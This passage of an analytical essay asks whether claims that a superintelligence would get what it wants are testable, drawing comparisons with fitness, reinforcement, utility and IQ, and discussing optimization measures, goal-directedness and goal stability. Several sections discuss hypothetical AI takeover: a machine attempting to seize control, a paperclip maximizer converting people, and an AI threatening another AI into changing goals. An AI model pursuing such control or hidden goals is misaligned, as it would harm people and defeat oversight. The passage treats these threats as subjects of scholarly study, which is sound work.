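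Patel's alternative may suggest an answer, since an automated firm would have the customers, contracts and money that a new AI system lacks. Another reader doubted that outcompeting people is very different from outthinking them, since Amazon wins partly by thinking hard, as an organisation, about its supply chain. If firms hand over their decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, AI systems could come to control a great deal without having to outwit anyone.

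In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power, the ability to modify one's environment, matters for AI's effects, and they want to discuss it rather than intelligence. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today but people and organisations keep most of the control.

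Narayanan and Kapoor also count tools as part of human ability. The writer Scott Alexander had objected that evolution on the African savannah gave humans no reason to be close to the best possible forecasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reply that they never claimed a savannah-dweller could predict elections. They argue that people today are capable because they have mastered their tools, which now include AI, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people who have AI of their own. This is reasonable if the question is who would prevail. But the same standard should credit an AI system with every tool it can use, so the comparison depends on which tools each side controls.

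The guide adds that many of the limits on AI systems' power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. The words "should be" make this partly a recommendation, since people can choose how much money and authority to give a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that many readers find their view almost tautological, and that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. But the claim about external limits is substantive, because it would be false if a system could improve itself enough to get around the limits or to persuade people to remove them.

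## Circular definitions in biology, psychology and economics

Biologists, psychologists and economists have all faced the complaint that a central claim of their field is true by definition. Their answers help show when we can still learn something new from a property defined by its results.

### Dormitive virtue

The standard example of an empty explanation comes from Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*. Doctors examining a medical student ask him why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep, and they applaud and admit him to the profession.

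Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects the objections to this answer. If the dormitive virtue is just opium's tendency to put people to sleep, the student has repeated the question. If it is something further inside the opium, he hasn't said what, and the only evidence for it is the sleep it is supposed to explain. Either way, he leaves out the mechanism. A modern doctor could say that opium contains morphine, which resembles some of the body's own molecules and binds to receptors in the brain.

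In a passage reproduced in *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009), the philosopher C. S. Peirce described the student as replacing a description with an abstract noun. The usual view, which Peirce had once shared, is that this changes the wording but not the thought.

The student's answer is still informative. Taylor points out that it directs us to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. "Opium has a dormitive virtue" is also a substantive claim, since the same claim about flour would be false. The mistake is to offer it as the reason opium puts people to sleep. Similarly, learning that a machine succeeds at whatever it aims for would be important, but it wouldn't explain any of the machine's successes.

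Gregory (1996), in *Right Author, Wrong Play*, a mailing-list message, quotes a variation on the story in which the doctor suspects that he could extract and concentrate the dormitive virtue by shaking the powder in ether and water. He would then expect a small dose of the extract to work as well as a large dose of powder. That could be false, so the phrase now leads to a testable prediction, even though the doctor still knows nothing about morphine.

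### Fitness

Herbert Spencer summed up Darwin's theory of natural selection as the survival of the fittest. If the fittest organisms are defined as those that actually survive and reproduce most, this summary is true by definition. Some biologists have defined fitness this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* cites C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those most effective at leaving gametes (eggs or sperm) to the next generation.

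In 1979 Susan Mills and John Beatty answered that fitness is a *propensity*, a tendency to leave offspring that an organism has even if it never leaves any, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, a recent defence of this view, shows how to calculate this tendency. Suppose a wildebeest has a 0.3 chance of leaving no offspring, 0.2 of leaving one, 0.3 of leaving two and 0.2 of leaving three. Its expected number of offspring is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.4. If lightning kills it before it breeds, its fitness was still 1.4, and a less fit neighbour may well leave more young.

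This separates fitness from the outcome in any one case. But the general principle is still true by definition, because "fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring" now follows from what "fitter" means. The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts that the principle may be a necessary truth and argues that it can still help to explain what happens. The informative claims are then specific ones, such as "in this forest, plants that tolerate shade are fitter than plants that don't", which a botanist could find to be false.

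Likewise, adding "probably" to the success claim that "a superintelligence would get what it wants" makes it more modest, but it is still a tautology if "superintelligence" means a system that would probably get what it wants.

Byerly (1986), in *Fitness as a function*, objects that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why something dissolves, and at best points towards an explanation. This is the same complaint as the one about dormitive virtue. Mills and Beatty's supporters can reply that an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce depends on its traits and surroundings, which biologists can investigate.

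A more technical objection is that the expected number of offspring can mismeasure fitness. For example, an annual plant might come in two types. Every plant of type A leaves two offspring each year. Every plant of type B leaves one offspring in odd years and three in even years, which also averages two. If each type starts with one plant, after ten years there are 1,024 plants of type A and 243 of type B. The two types have equal fitness by this measure, even though A has far outgrown B.

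Robert Brandon, another originator of the propensity view, responded by subtracting an amount that depends on how much offspring numbers vary. He gave no general formula for this amount and said it had to be worked out case by case. The Encyclopedia says the list of necessary corrections may have no end, because competitors keep evolving new strategies. If biologists could pick the correction after counting the offspring, their measure of fitness would fit any result, and the charge of tautology would return.

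*Much Ado About ‘N’othing* argues that the mistake was using the wrong average. When good and bad years affect a whole type at once, its yearly growth rates multiply, so the right average is the geometric mean, the constant yearly multiplier that would produce the same growth. For type B this is √(1 × 3), or about 1.73, and multiplying by it ten times gives 243. When each plant's luck is independent of the others', the ordinary average is correct. Biologists can therefore choose the average from how offspring numbers vary, without checking which type won.

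Fitness is also hard to measure by counting offspring. Suppose past counts suggest that two populations reproduce in a ratio of 7 to 3, but in the latest generation they leave equal numbers. The fitter population may have been unlucky this time, or the two may always have been equally fit and the earlier ratio was luck. Older counts don't settle the question, because they could also reflect luck. The Encyclopedia's solution is to look at how well each organism's traits suit its environment, for example whether its fur is thick enough for the winters. But nobody can list everything an organism needs to do well in its environment, which is one reason biologists went back to counting offspring.

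### Reinforcement

Under the psychologist Edward Thorndike's *law of effect*, animals come to repeat actions that have satisfying consequences. Later psychologists called such a consequence a *reinforcer*, and B. F. Skinner defined a reinforcer by its power to strengthen the behaviour it follows. Critics complained that under this definition, "the rat learned because we reinforced it" means "the rat learned because it learned".

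Paul Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, answered with a story in which a Martian who knows nothing of hunger or pleasure watches a rat run repeatedly through a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but eventually it nearly always turns right. When it turns right, it twists its body to the right and ends up nearer a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, in a box with knots in the wood, and beside a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these consequences one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter, and much more so to a rat that hasn't eaten recently.

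The Martian can now call sunflower seeds a reinforcer, meaning something that strengthens at least one kind of behaviour. So far it has only named what it saw. It then tries the seeds with other behaviours and finds that they also get rats to press levers, pull chains and roll marbles. It finds the same with other reinforcers. Meehl calls the resulting generalisation the *Weak Law of Effect*: anything that reinforces one behaviour will reinforce every other behaviour the animal can learn.

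This doesn't follow from the definition. Meehl says it would be disproved if psychologists found something that strengthens one behaviour but not another that they already know the animal can learn. The law does have exceptions. For example, it would be nearly impossible to train a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, even with food as the reward. Meehl allows this exception because we can identify what interferes with the training, the cat's urge to eat the liver. If psychologists could blame a hidden urge every time training failed, they couldn't test the law.

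Meehl compares the definition of a reinforcer to that of force in physics. A force is whatever accelerates a mass, but Hans Christian Ørsted still had to discover that an electric current would move a compass needle, because nobody could have worked it out from the definition.

Meehl is less confident about the *Strong Law of Effect*, the claim that all learning requires a reinforcer of this general kind. In some experiments, rats wandered through a maze unrewarded, and their errors fell sharply once they found food there, which suggests they had already been learning the route. Meehl notes that the fall in errors did come after a reinforcement, so the result doesn't contradict the law as worded. He admits that it would be hard to design an experiment that could refute the law as long as it doesn't mention amounts or times, so a claim that isn't a tautology can still be too vague to test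 well.

### Utility

Economists often assume that people choose whatever gives them the most utility, meaning whatever they value most. If the only evidence that someone values pears is that she buys them, saying that she buys pears because they give her utility seems to explain nothing.

On its own, the assumption that people maximise utility is compatible with anything they might do. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that any list of purchases fits a shopper who is indifferent between all possible baskets. Such a shopper considers every basket equally good, so any purchase counts as the best available. Likewise, any sequence would fit the claim that Yudkowsky's coin preferred whatever sequence it produced.

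The claim gains content once economists add that the shopper would always rather have more. Suppose she makes these purchases.

| Week | Apple price | Pear price | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 1 pear | £9 | £6 |
| Second | £1 | £2 | 1 apple, 4 pears | £9 | £6 |

In the first week she could have bought the pear-heavy basket and spent the remaining £3 on extra fruit. She didn't, so she must prefer the apple-heavy basket. In the second week she passed up the apple-heavy basket when it was cheaper, so she must prefer the pear-heavy one. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed set of preferences can produce both choices.

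A shopper's choices can also form longer cycles, showing that she prefers one basket to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* rules out all such cycles. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a shopper's purchases obey the axiom, she could have been maximising some utility function in which more counts as better. This version of the theory therefore implies nothing about a list of purchases except that it obeys the axiom.

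People do sometimes break the rule. *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game* (Engle-Warnick and Mishagina, 2016) reports that when people in a laboratory chose how to divide money with another person, their violations were systematically related to the prices of giving and keeping.

A defender can still explain away a violation. *Is the weak axiom of revealed preference falsifiable* cites a textbook remark that, strictly speaking, bread today and bread tomorrow are different goods. If second-week pears are a different good from first-week pears, the shopper hasn't contradicted herself. The test therefore also assumes that her tastes and the goods stay the same for long enough. Passing it would show only that her choices are consistent, not that she is good at getting what she wants.

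### Intelligence tests

Boring's remark that intelligence is what the tests test sounds like the student's answer about opium. Hand (2007) objects in *The concept of intelligence* that, under this definition, it makes no sense to say IQ tests fail to measure intelligence, yet many people say so and everyone understands them. Hand thinks the ordinary word refers to an aptitude, which shows in how easily someone learns certain things rather than in how well they can already do them.

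But Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, a short article from 1923, offered the remark only as a starting point. He called it a narrow definition, expected further observation to extend it, and wished psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence". He then listed several findings that the definition doesn't guarantee. Adults who retake a test get much the same score. People who do better than others on one test usually do better on another. Children improve as they grow, but from about age five they tend to keep their place among children their age.

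Scores on different tests were correlated. Otherwise, "what the tests test" would have referred to a different thing for each test. Boring explained the correlation by supposing that every test draws on a common factor, which he called intelligence, as well as on special abilities such as arithmetic. A combined score represents the common factor better because the special abilities tend to cancel out.

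Psychologists can also use correlations to measure how well a score predicts things other than test results. For example, Boring treats a capacity that has a 60 percent correlation with test scores as roughly 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent something else. (Statisticians now usually square the correlation, so scores would account for 36 percent of the variation.) The prediction can also fail, as it did for competent US army surgeons who did badly on the army's tests. Boring suggested that they had the necessary skill but had taken longer to acquire it.

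Intelligence testers and their critics fiercely disputed how much a score predicts. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, Walter Lippmann (1922) compared the testers' ambitions to asking a committee for a one-hour test that would measure any man's athletic capacity for his whole career. Yet in *The Abuse of the Tests* (1922), he accepted that intelligence tests might help considerably to sort children into school classes. Whether a test can do either job depends on what happens to the people who take it, and no definition of intelligence can settle that.

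### Three conditions for content

These cases suggest three conditions that a property defined by results has to meet if it is to explain or predict anything.

One condition is that we can measure the property apart from the result it is supposed to explain. The measurement can still rely on other results of the same kind. The Martian identified sunflower seeds as a reinforcer by their effect on a rat's turns in a maze, and could then use this to explain why another rat presses a lever. The medical student's explanation fails this condition because his only evidence for the dormitive virtue is the sleep he was asked to explain.

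The property also has to carry over to new cases. If sunflower seeds had worked only for right turns in one maze, "reinforcer" would have been a label for a single observation. This condition is a matter of degree. Intelligence test scores predict performance on other intelligence tests well, but performance in surgery less well.

Finally, some pattern of results has to count against the claim. Afriat's theorem identifies that pattern exactly for shoppers whose tastes don't change, while the Strong Law of Effect is too vague about timing to rule out much. An excuse for a failed prediction is legitimate if someone can check it separately, as with the cat and the liver, but it makes the claim empty if the failure is the only evidence for it.

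### How far the comparison with AI holds

"Good at achieving goals" can work like "reinforcer". Researchers can measure how well a machine achieves some goals, predict that it will achieve others, and test that prediction. They can already do this with today's AI models by checking whether those that do well on some tests also do well on different ones. So a definition of intelligence can mention success, as long as the successes used to measure a machine's intelligence aren't the ones its intelligence is meant to explain.

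The comparison is weaker for a superintelligence, because there isn't one to measure. Meehl had rats and sunflower seeds, and Boring had many people's scores. Anyone making the success claim has to extrapolate from people and weaker machines, so the property must carry over to much higher ability as well as to new tasks. Another of Meehl's examples, Hooke's law, shows the risk. A spring stretches in proportion to the force on it when the load is small, but a heavy enough load will deform or break it. Meehl also says that because species differ, psychologists need many more facts before they can predict what will reinforce a particular animal. A superintelligence might differ from current AI systems more than a cat differs from a rat.

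Evidence against the AI risk claim would also be harder to collect. Biologists can test a small difference in fitness by counting the offspring of thousands of organisms, but the risk argument may concern a single machine and a single attempt to take control. If the machine succeeds, people may not survive to record the result. If it fails after someone gave it a 90 percent chance, the failure is only weak evidence against that estimate, because attempts with a 90 percent chance of success should fail one time in ten.

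## What calling a system a strong optimizer predicts

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a version of the tautology charge. He believed that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, was a highly intelligent player, but he had no idea which moves Kasparov would make. He asks whether this belief leads him to expect anything in particular or just disguises his ignorance. His answer has become the main reply to the complaint that "a superintelligence would get what it wants" is empty.

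### The result without the moves

Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. He would guess either player's next move by picking whatever looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. But he would bet on Kasparov to win. A draw or a win for Mr G would be evidence against his belief that Kasparov is stronger, and the more confident he was, the stronger that evidence would be. So "Kasparov is the stronger player" is a substantive claim, even though it predicts only who wins.

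Similarly, when a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know, you can predict before you get into the car that you will arrive, even though you can't predict a single turn. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable because most shortcuts to a final result also give the steps along the way. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, you know at once that it will show heads after 100 minutes, and the same rule gives its face after 37.

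To predict that your friend will get you to the airport, you have to believe that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. Yudkowsky notes that knowing the city is a relation between the friend and the city. A brilliant navigator who arrived this morning might get lost. A similar forecast about a superintelligence needs a premise about how well the machine knows our world, and a high average score across environments doesn't establish that premise.

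We can also predict where some things without minds will end up without predicting the steps. A marble dropped into a bowl will settle at the bottom, whatever path it takes. Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* asked whether gravity or a pinball machine would count as an optimizer too. One replied that if they did, nearly everything would, and the term wouldn't be very useful. Yudkowsky therefore needs a rule for when calling something an optimizer is useful.

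### When the assumption pays for itself

He gives one in *Measuring Optimization Power*. You use some of your evidence to establish that there is an optimizer at all, some to work out its goal, and some to work out its strength. You then use what you have inferred to predict new outcomes, and the gain in accuracy has to exceed the amount of evidence you used to make those inferences.

Suppose a stranger joins a chess club and you are thinking of betting on her games. Ignoring draws, you give her an even chance in each game by default. She wins nine of her first ten, so you consider the alternative hypothesis that she is trying to win and has a 90 percent chance each time. You count 8 bits against this hypothesis: 1 for choosing between two goals, winning and losing, 3 for choosing one of eight levels of strength, and 4, an invented figure, for assuming an optimizer at all. You used the first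 ten games to infer her goal and strength, so you can't also count them as successful predictions.

The next 20 games will show whether the assumption helped you predict the results. We can measure your surprise at each result, in bits, as the base-two logarithm of 1 divided by the probability you gave it. If you give her even chances, your surprise is 1 bit whatever the result. If you give her a 90 percent chance of winning, your surprise is only 0.15 bits when she wins but 3.3 bits when she loses.

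| Wins in the next 20 games | Surprise with even chances | Surprise with a 90 percent chance | Bits saved | Bits saved, minus the 8 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| 18 | 20 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 20 | 15.7 | 4.3 | −3.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 34.7 | −14.7 | −22.7 |

If she wins 18, the assumption has improved your predictions enough to justify making it. If she wins 16, she is probably better than average, but you would need about twice as many games at that rate to justify the assumption. If she wins ten, you would have predicted the results far better by assuming even chances. Her strength was only a record of wins, but "she is a strong player" could still have turned out false. As with Meehl's reinforcers, the results used to measure the property are different from the ones it is used to predict.

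Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better description that doesn't mention optimization. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is simpler than "it wants to land heads" and predicts just as much. Optimization is the better explanation when disturbances change the route but not the destination. If the police close a road, your friend takes another one. The marble also returns to the bottom of the bowl after a push, but simple laws of motion predict both its return and its path.

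A commenter on the essay found a gap in the argument that an unlikely success is strong evidence of an optimizer. Suppose you suspect that the stranger is secretly using a world-class chess program. She gets a result that someone moving at random would match or beat only once in 1,024 games, which is 10 bits of optimization. If the program would almost never do so badly, her result is evidence against your suspicion. The evidence depends on how likely the actual result is under each explanation. So anyone who claims that a superintelligence is at work has to say roughly how well it would do, and a mediocre outcome should then count against the claim.

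### A goal for every behaviour

At the chess club, you could assume the stranger was trying either to win or to lose. An unfamiliar machine's goal is much less obvious, and if we choose the goal after watching the machine, we can always find one that it achieves perfectly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described one such goal in 2018. The system gets 1 point whenever it does exactly what it would in fact do in that situation, and 0 for anything else. A robot whose motors twitch at random gets a perfect score, and so does a rock. By this standard every system is a perfect optimizer, so "it gets what it wants" is true of everything.

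Shah criticized an argument based on *coherence theorems*. Suppose you would pay a penny to swap a pear for an apple, another to swap the apple for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for a pear. A trader could take three pennies from you and leave you with the pear you started with. Roughly, the theorems show that an agent whose choices avoid all such traps acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't fall into traps that we can spot, so many readers concluded that it would have to pursue some goal single-mindedly.

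*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes Shah's objection: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. The objection does seem sound, since the twitching robot has no preferences that anyone could exploit to trick it out of its pennies.

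Shah thought people would probably build advanced AI systems that have goals, but because of facts about people and their methods rather than because of a theorem. Yudkowsky has since pointed to one such fact, which is that developers train AI systems by grading the outcomes they produce. A system that went round in circles would get poor grades, so training should remove the strange utility functions in Shah's recipe. That is a good reason to expect goals in systems trained this way, and it is a substantive claim about training. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) takes the intermediate position that coherence doesn't guarantee goals but does push systems towards them. The strength of that push would depend on the system.

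Another reply is to limit how complicated the goal may be. Anything whose behaviour has no description shorter than a full list of what it did then fails Yudkowsky's test, including the twitching robot and the coin whose supposed goal was its exact sequence of flips. The goal "win at Go", by contrast, is short and lets you predict the results of thousands of games.

The limit can't be too strict, because some real goals are complicated. People want many things, often with exceptions. Stating a goal that takes 2,000 bits could still shorten the full description of a system's behavior if the system acted on that goal in a million decisions. The number of bits also depends on the language we use to describe the goal, and universal intelligence has the same problem.

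*Intelligent Behaviour* (Coelho Mollo, 2022) relies on judgement instead of a formula. On this account, intelligent behaviour has to suit goals that the system "plausibly possesses", and one-off successes better explained by luck don't count. These conditions exclude the twitching robot, but people who disagree about an AI system's goals may also disagree about which goals are plausible.

Another test is to change the effects of the system's actions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Zachary Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if it knew that its actions had different effects. If someone rewired a car so that turning the wheel left made it go right, your friend would soon steer the other way, while the robot would keep twitching as before. Shah's recipe fits the robot equally well before and after the rewiring, but only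 because it doesn't predict what the robot will do.

### The intentional stance

Yudkowsky borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for deciding to treat something as an optimizer, which is taking the *intentional stance*. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains that you first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. You then work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. For example, you can predict that a chess computer won't take your knight if it sees that it would lose a rook by doing so, even if you know nothing about its circuits.

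Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts that a thing will do what it was built to do. The design stance is enough to predict an alarm clock unless someone fills it with liquid helium, in which case you need the physical stance. He also compares all three with astrology. People could in principle have been "astrological systems", whose lives were predictable from the date and hour of their birth, but as far as we know, nobody is. When a horoscope comes true, it is either by luck or because it was worded so vaguely that almost anything would have fitted. The intentional stance is useful because its predictions are specific and mostly come true.

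For Dennett, anything that we can predict reliably and in great detail this way really has beliefs. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post, objects that he is inconsistent. He says that having goals just is being predictable by this method, yet he rules out his lectern because giving it desires adds nothing to what we could already predict. That appears to assume some objective limit on what has goals. Dennett holds that the pattern is real but only someone who uses the strategy can see it. In a passage that *The intentional stance* reproduces, he says that our successful predictions about one another would look like miracles to an observer without the strategy, such as a Martian who knew only physics.

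Yudkowsky puts more weight on the observer's limitations. He thinks a powerful enough mind might not need to treat humans as optimizers, because it could model our brains as mechanisms. The success claim can hold on either view, because it requires only that the machine behaves as the stance predicts, whether or not it has beliefs and desires in any deeper sense.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. It starts with three of Dennett's examples. Physics describes a falling stone more simply than saying that it wants to reach the ground, because you would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. AlphaGo's neural network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a shorter description.

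In their experiment, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. One hypothesis is that the triangle is a device that follows a fixed rule, choosing each move based on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. There are about 10^14 such rules. The other hypothesis is that it is an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. Both hypotheses allow for occasional errors and begin with a probability of 1/2. Orseau and colleagues calculated how well each predicted the triangle's moves. The numbers below measure surprise, as in the chess example but in units of about 1.4 bits, so the lower number indicates the better description.

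| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle travels to the magenta balloon, "agent" is a better description of it than "device" by odds of about 940 to 1. "Agent" is also the better description when the triangle travels slowly to the blue balloon, because that balloon is hard to reach by following simple rules. So a system can be bad at pursuing a goal and still count as pursuing it. When the triangle moves at random, neither description predicts its movements well, and "device" is only slightly better.

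These results depend on what the researchers allowed as a device and as a goal. For example, their list of goals didn't include "avoid walls". If a device could be any computer program, one of the devices would contain the agent's whole method of planning, and describing an agent as a device would never add more than the length of that program to the description. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and varies with the observer's background knowledge.

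*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a test based on a system's inner workings rather than on comparing predictions. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Given a system and a specific POMDP, the test checks whether the system's inner workings are consistent with holding sensible beliefs about what it can't see and acting optimally on them. Whoever applies the test has to specify the POMDP first, so they can't choose a goal to match the behaviour. But passing shows only that the interpretation is possible, and another might fit equally well.

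A more recent measure, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, scores a system as goal-directed to the extent that "it is optimizing this goal" predicts its decisions well. A mouse that heads steadily for some cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise several problems with this. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is as good as any other, so a wandering mouse and a determined one look the same. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, which handles this case. A harder problem is identifying which goal the mouse has. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and in a maze with one piece of cheese all three lead to the same moves.

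A second mouse makes the calculation much harder. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to consider that the other may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Each has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the number of strategies to consider grows exponentially. This matters for the success claim because a superintelligence would be dealing with people, and perhaps other machines, trying to anticipate it.

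Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score for it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Even if they are right, a model that fits can still make testable predictions. A more worrying problem is that more than one goal can fit the same actions. A machine that has always acted as if it wanted to help people might equally have wanted their approval, and the difference could first appear in a situation nobody had tested.

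### The paperclip maximizer that changes its mind

In a standard thought experiment about AI risk, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, recalls the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asking why such an intelligent machine couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal by some more fundamental standard, and switch to it.

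The mathematician Häggström answered that the machine would then never have had the paperclip goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, and then pursue that instead". Whatever the machine does, someone can use Shah's recipe to describe a goal it had all along. On this reading, "a paperclip maximizer would never adopt a better goal" can't be refuted, and we can't use it to predict how any machine will behave.

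He also gives a causal reason to expect goals to last. A machine considering a new goal has to judge it by its current one, which here is making paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and then destroy every paperclip it finds, unless the machine takes up ecosystem preservation. If the machine agrees, the other AI will maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. The machine agrees because that means more paperclips. If this reasoning is right, a machine would give up its goal for a bribe of this kind but not for a good moral argument, and an experiment could show that prediction to be wrong.

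Häggström's answer to Lindenfors assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, such as making paperclips. That assumption is part of the theory he is defending, and he admits that relying on it has "a bit of circularity to it". If there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and obey, no such goal would be stable.

Suppose a machine makes paperclips for 1,000 days and then starts planting forests. One observer says its goal changed on day 1,000. Another says it always had the goal "paperclips until day 1,000, then forests". Each description needs about 10 bits to specify the date, so neither is much simpler. Both also imply the same past and future behavior, so no observation could distinguish them. A third observer says the machine will switch whenever it reads a certain argument for conservation. This claim can be tested, because it would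 be false if an identical machine read the argument on day 200 and didn't switch.

Orseau and colleagues tested a simple version of this case. Their triangle heads for the magenta balloon, turns round before reaching it, and goes to the green one. The device hypothesis scores 64.5, where lower is better. The hypothesis of an agent with one unchanging goal scores 92.1, because much of the journey goes the wrong way for that goal. The hypothesis of an agent that may change its goal scores 30.3, even with a penalty for each change. So behaviour can be evidence that a system's goal changed. But the only unchanging goals they considered were the four balloons. If they could have added "magenta for a while, then green" after watching the triangle, that unchanging goal would have fitted too. A claim that a machine's goal never changes can therefore be refuted only if the people making it specify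 the goal beforehand.

Researchers could also look for the goal inside the machine. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera, who trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether it had received frequent or only occasional feedback in training. Xu and Rivera took occasional feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. If such methods could identify specific goals, they would provide a separate check on Häggström's answer. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that they can, because the methods have the same difficulty telling one goal from a slightly more detailed one.

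### Chess has a track record

The rules of chess fix the goal, and players have a record of results. *Chess and Informatics* recounts that in 1968 the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and another AI researcher that no computer would beat him within ten years, and that he won the deciding match in 1978 by 4.5 to 1.5, losing one game. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Yudkowsky's example of a strong player, by 3.5 to 2.5. People who bet on these matches could study earlier games, and they soon found out whether they were right.

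A superintelligence has no past behaviour to study. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call predictions of doom untestable in the title of their response to critics such as Yudkowsky and Soares, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Proponents can still argue from what is known about AI in general. *grokking the intentional stance* notes that predicting a system's behaviour in situations unlike any observed so far requires further assumptions, such as how it works inside, whether past trends will continue, or what behaviour training tends to produce. In Yudkowsky's accounting, each of these assumptions counts against the prediction, and no superintelligence has yet produced any results to offset them.

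## Whether one capacity lies behind many abilities

You can average any list of scores, even if they are unrelated. A school could average a pupil's marks in chess, swimming and French, but the average would help predict the pupil's mark in carpentry only if pupils who are good at some things tend to be good at others.

This matters for the success claim because nobody has tested whether a machine can achieve its goals against human opposition. To predict that from existing tests, we need to know whether abilities rise together and, if so, whether they have a common cause.

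### Betterness

Robin Hanson doubted that one capacity lies behind many abilities in his 2011 blog post *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagined someone who discovers a grand unified theory of betterness and uses it to improve his health, wealth, work ethic and the theory itself. After a few rounds, this person can start a better business, win elections or build a better army, and soon he rules the world.

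Nobody worries about this, because "better" mostly describes what we want, and we have little reason to expect one discovery to improve both jokes and weapons. Hanson thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" similarly, to mean mental betterness. In his view, an intelligent thing has many useful capabilities, not a single one called intelligence. Making it smarter requires improving a wide range of them, which generally can't be done quickly. He makes an exception for someone whom a drug has left hardly able to think, since getting rid of the drug improves many abilities at once.

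Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that the comparison was unfair. He argued that the idea of a general mechanism behind better tea, better cars and better planets is incoherent, whereas the idea of a mechanism that supports all kinds of intelligent behaviour, and that can be improved, is perfectly reasonable.

Loosemore is right that such a mechanism could exist. A cup of tea and a car have no working parts in common, but a person uses the same brain to play chess, tell jokes and speak French. Hanson's own exception supports Loosemore, since a drug couldn't dull so many abilities unless they all depended on something it affects. But abilities can depend on the same thing without improving when you increase it, just as the machines in a factory all stop in a power cut but wouldn't all work better at a higher voltage.

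Another commenter suggested that nobody would need a theory, because you could add a batch of artificial neurons, see whether the system ran mazes better, and carry on by trial and error. Developers later did something closer to this than to Hanson's grand theory. Kearns (2026) recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* how they found that language models get steadily better at predicting text as their size, training data and computing power increase in the right proportions. Larger models also turned out to be better at summarising, answering questions and much else. Scaling up was expensive, but it was a single kind of change that improved many abilities, and Hanson had thought such a change would be very hard to find.

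Scott Alexander has defended the word "intelligence" by comparing it to "strength", another ordinary, fuzzy concept. Different measures of strength are correlated, and we can call one person stronger than another without believing in a pure essence of strength. This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" is meaningless, but it doesn't show that correlations found in people will hold in machines. People who can lift heavy weights can usually throw a ball a fair distance too, but a crane, which can lift more than any weightlifter, can't throw one at all.

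### The general factor in people

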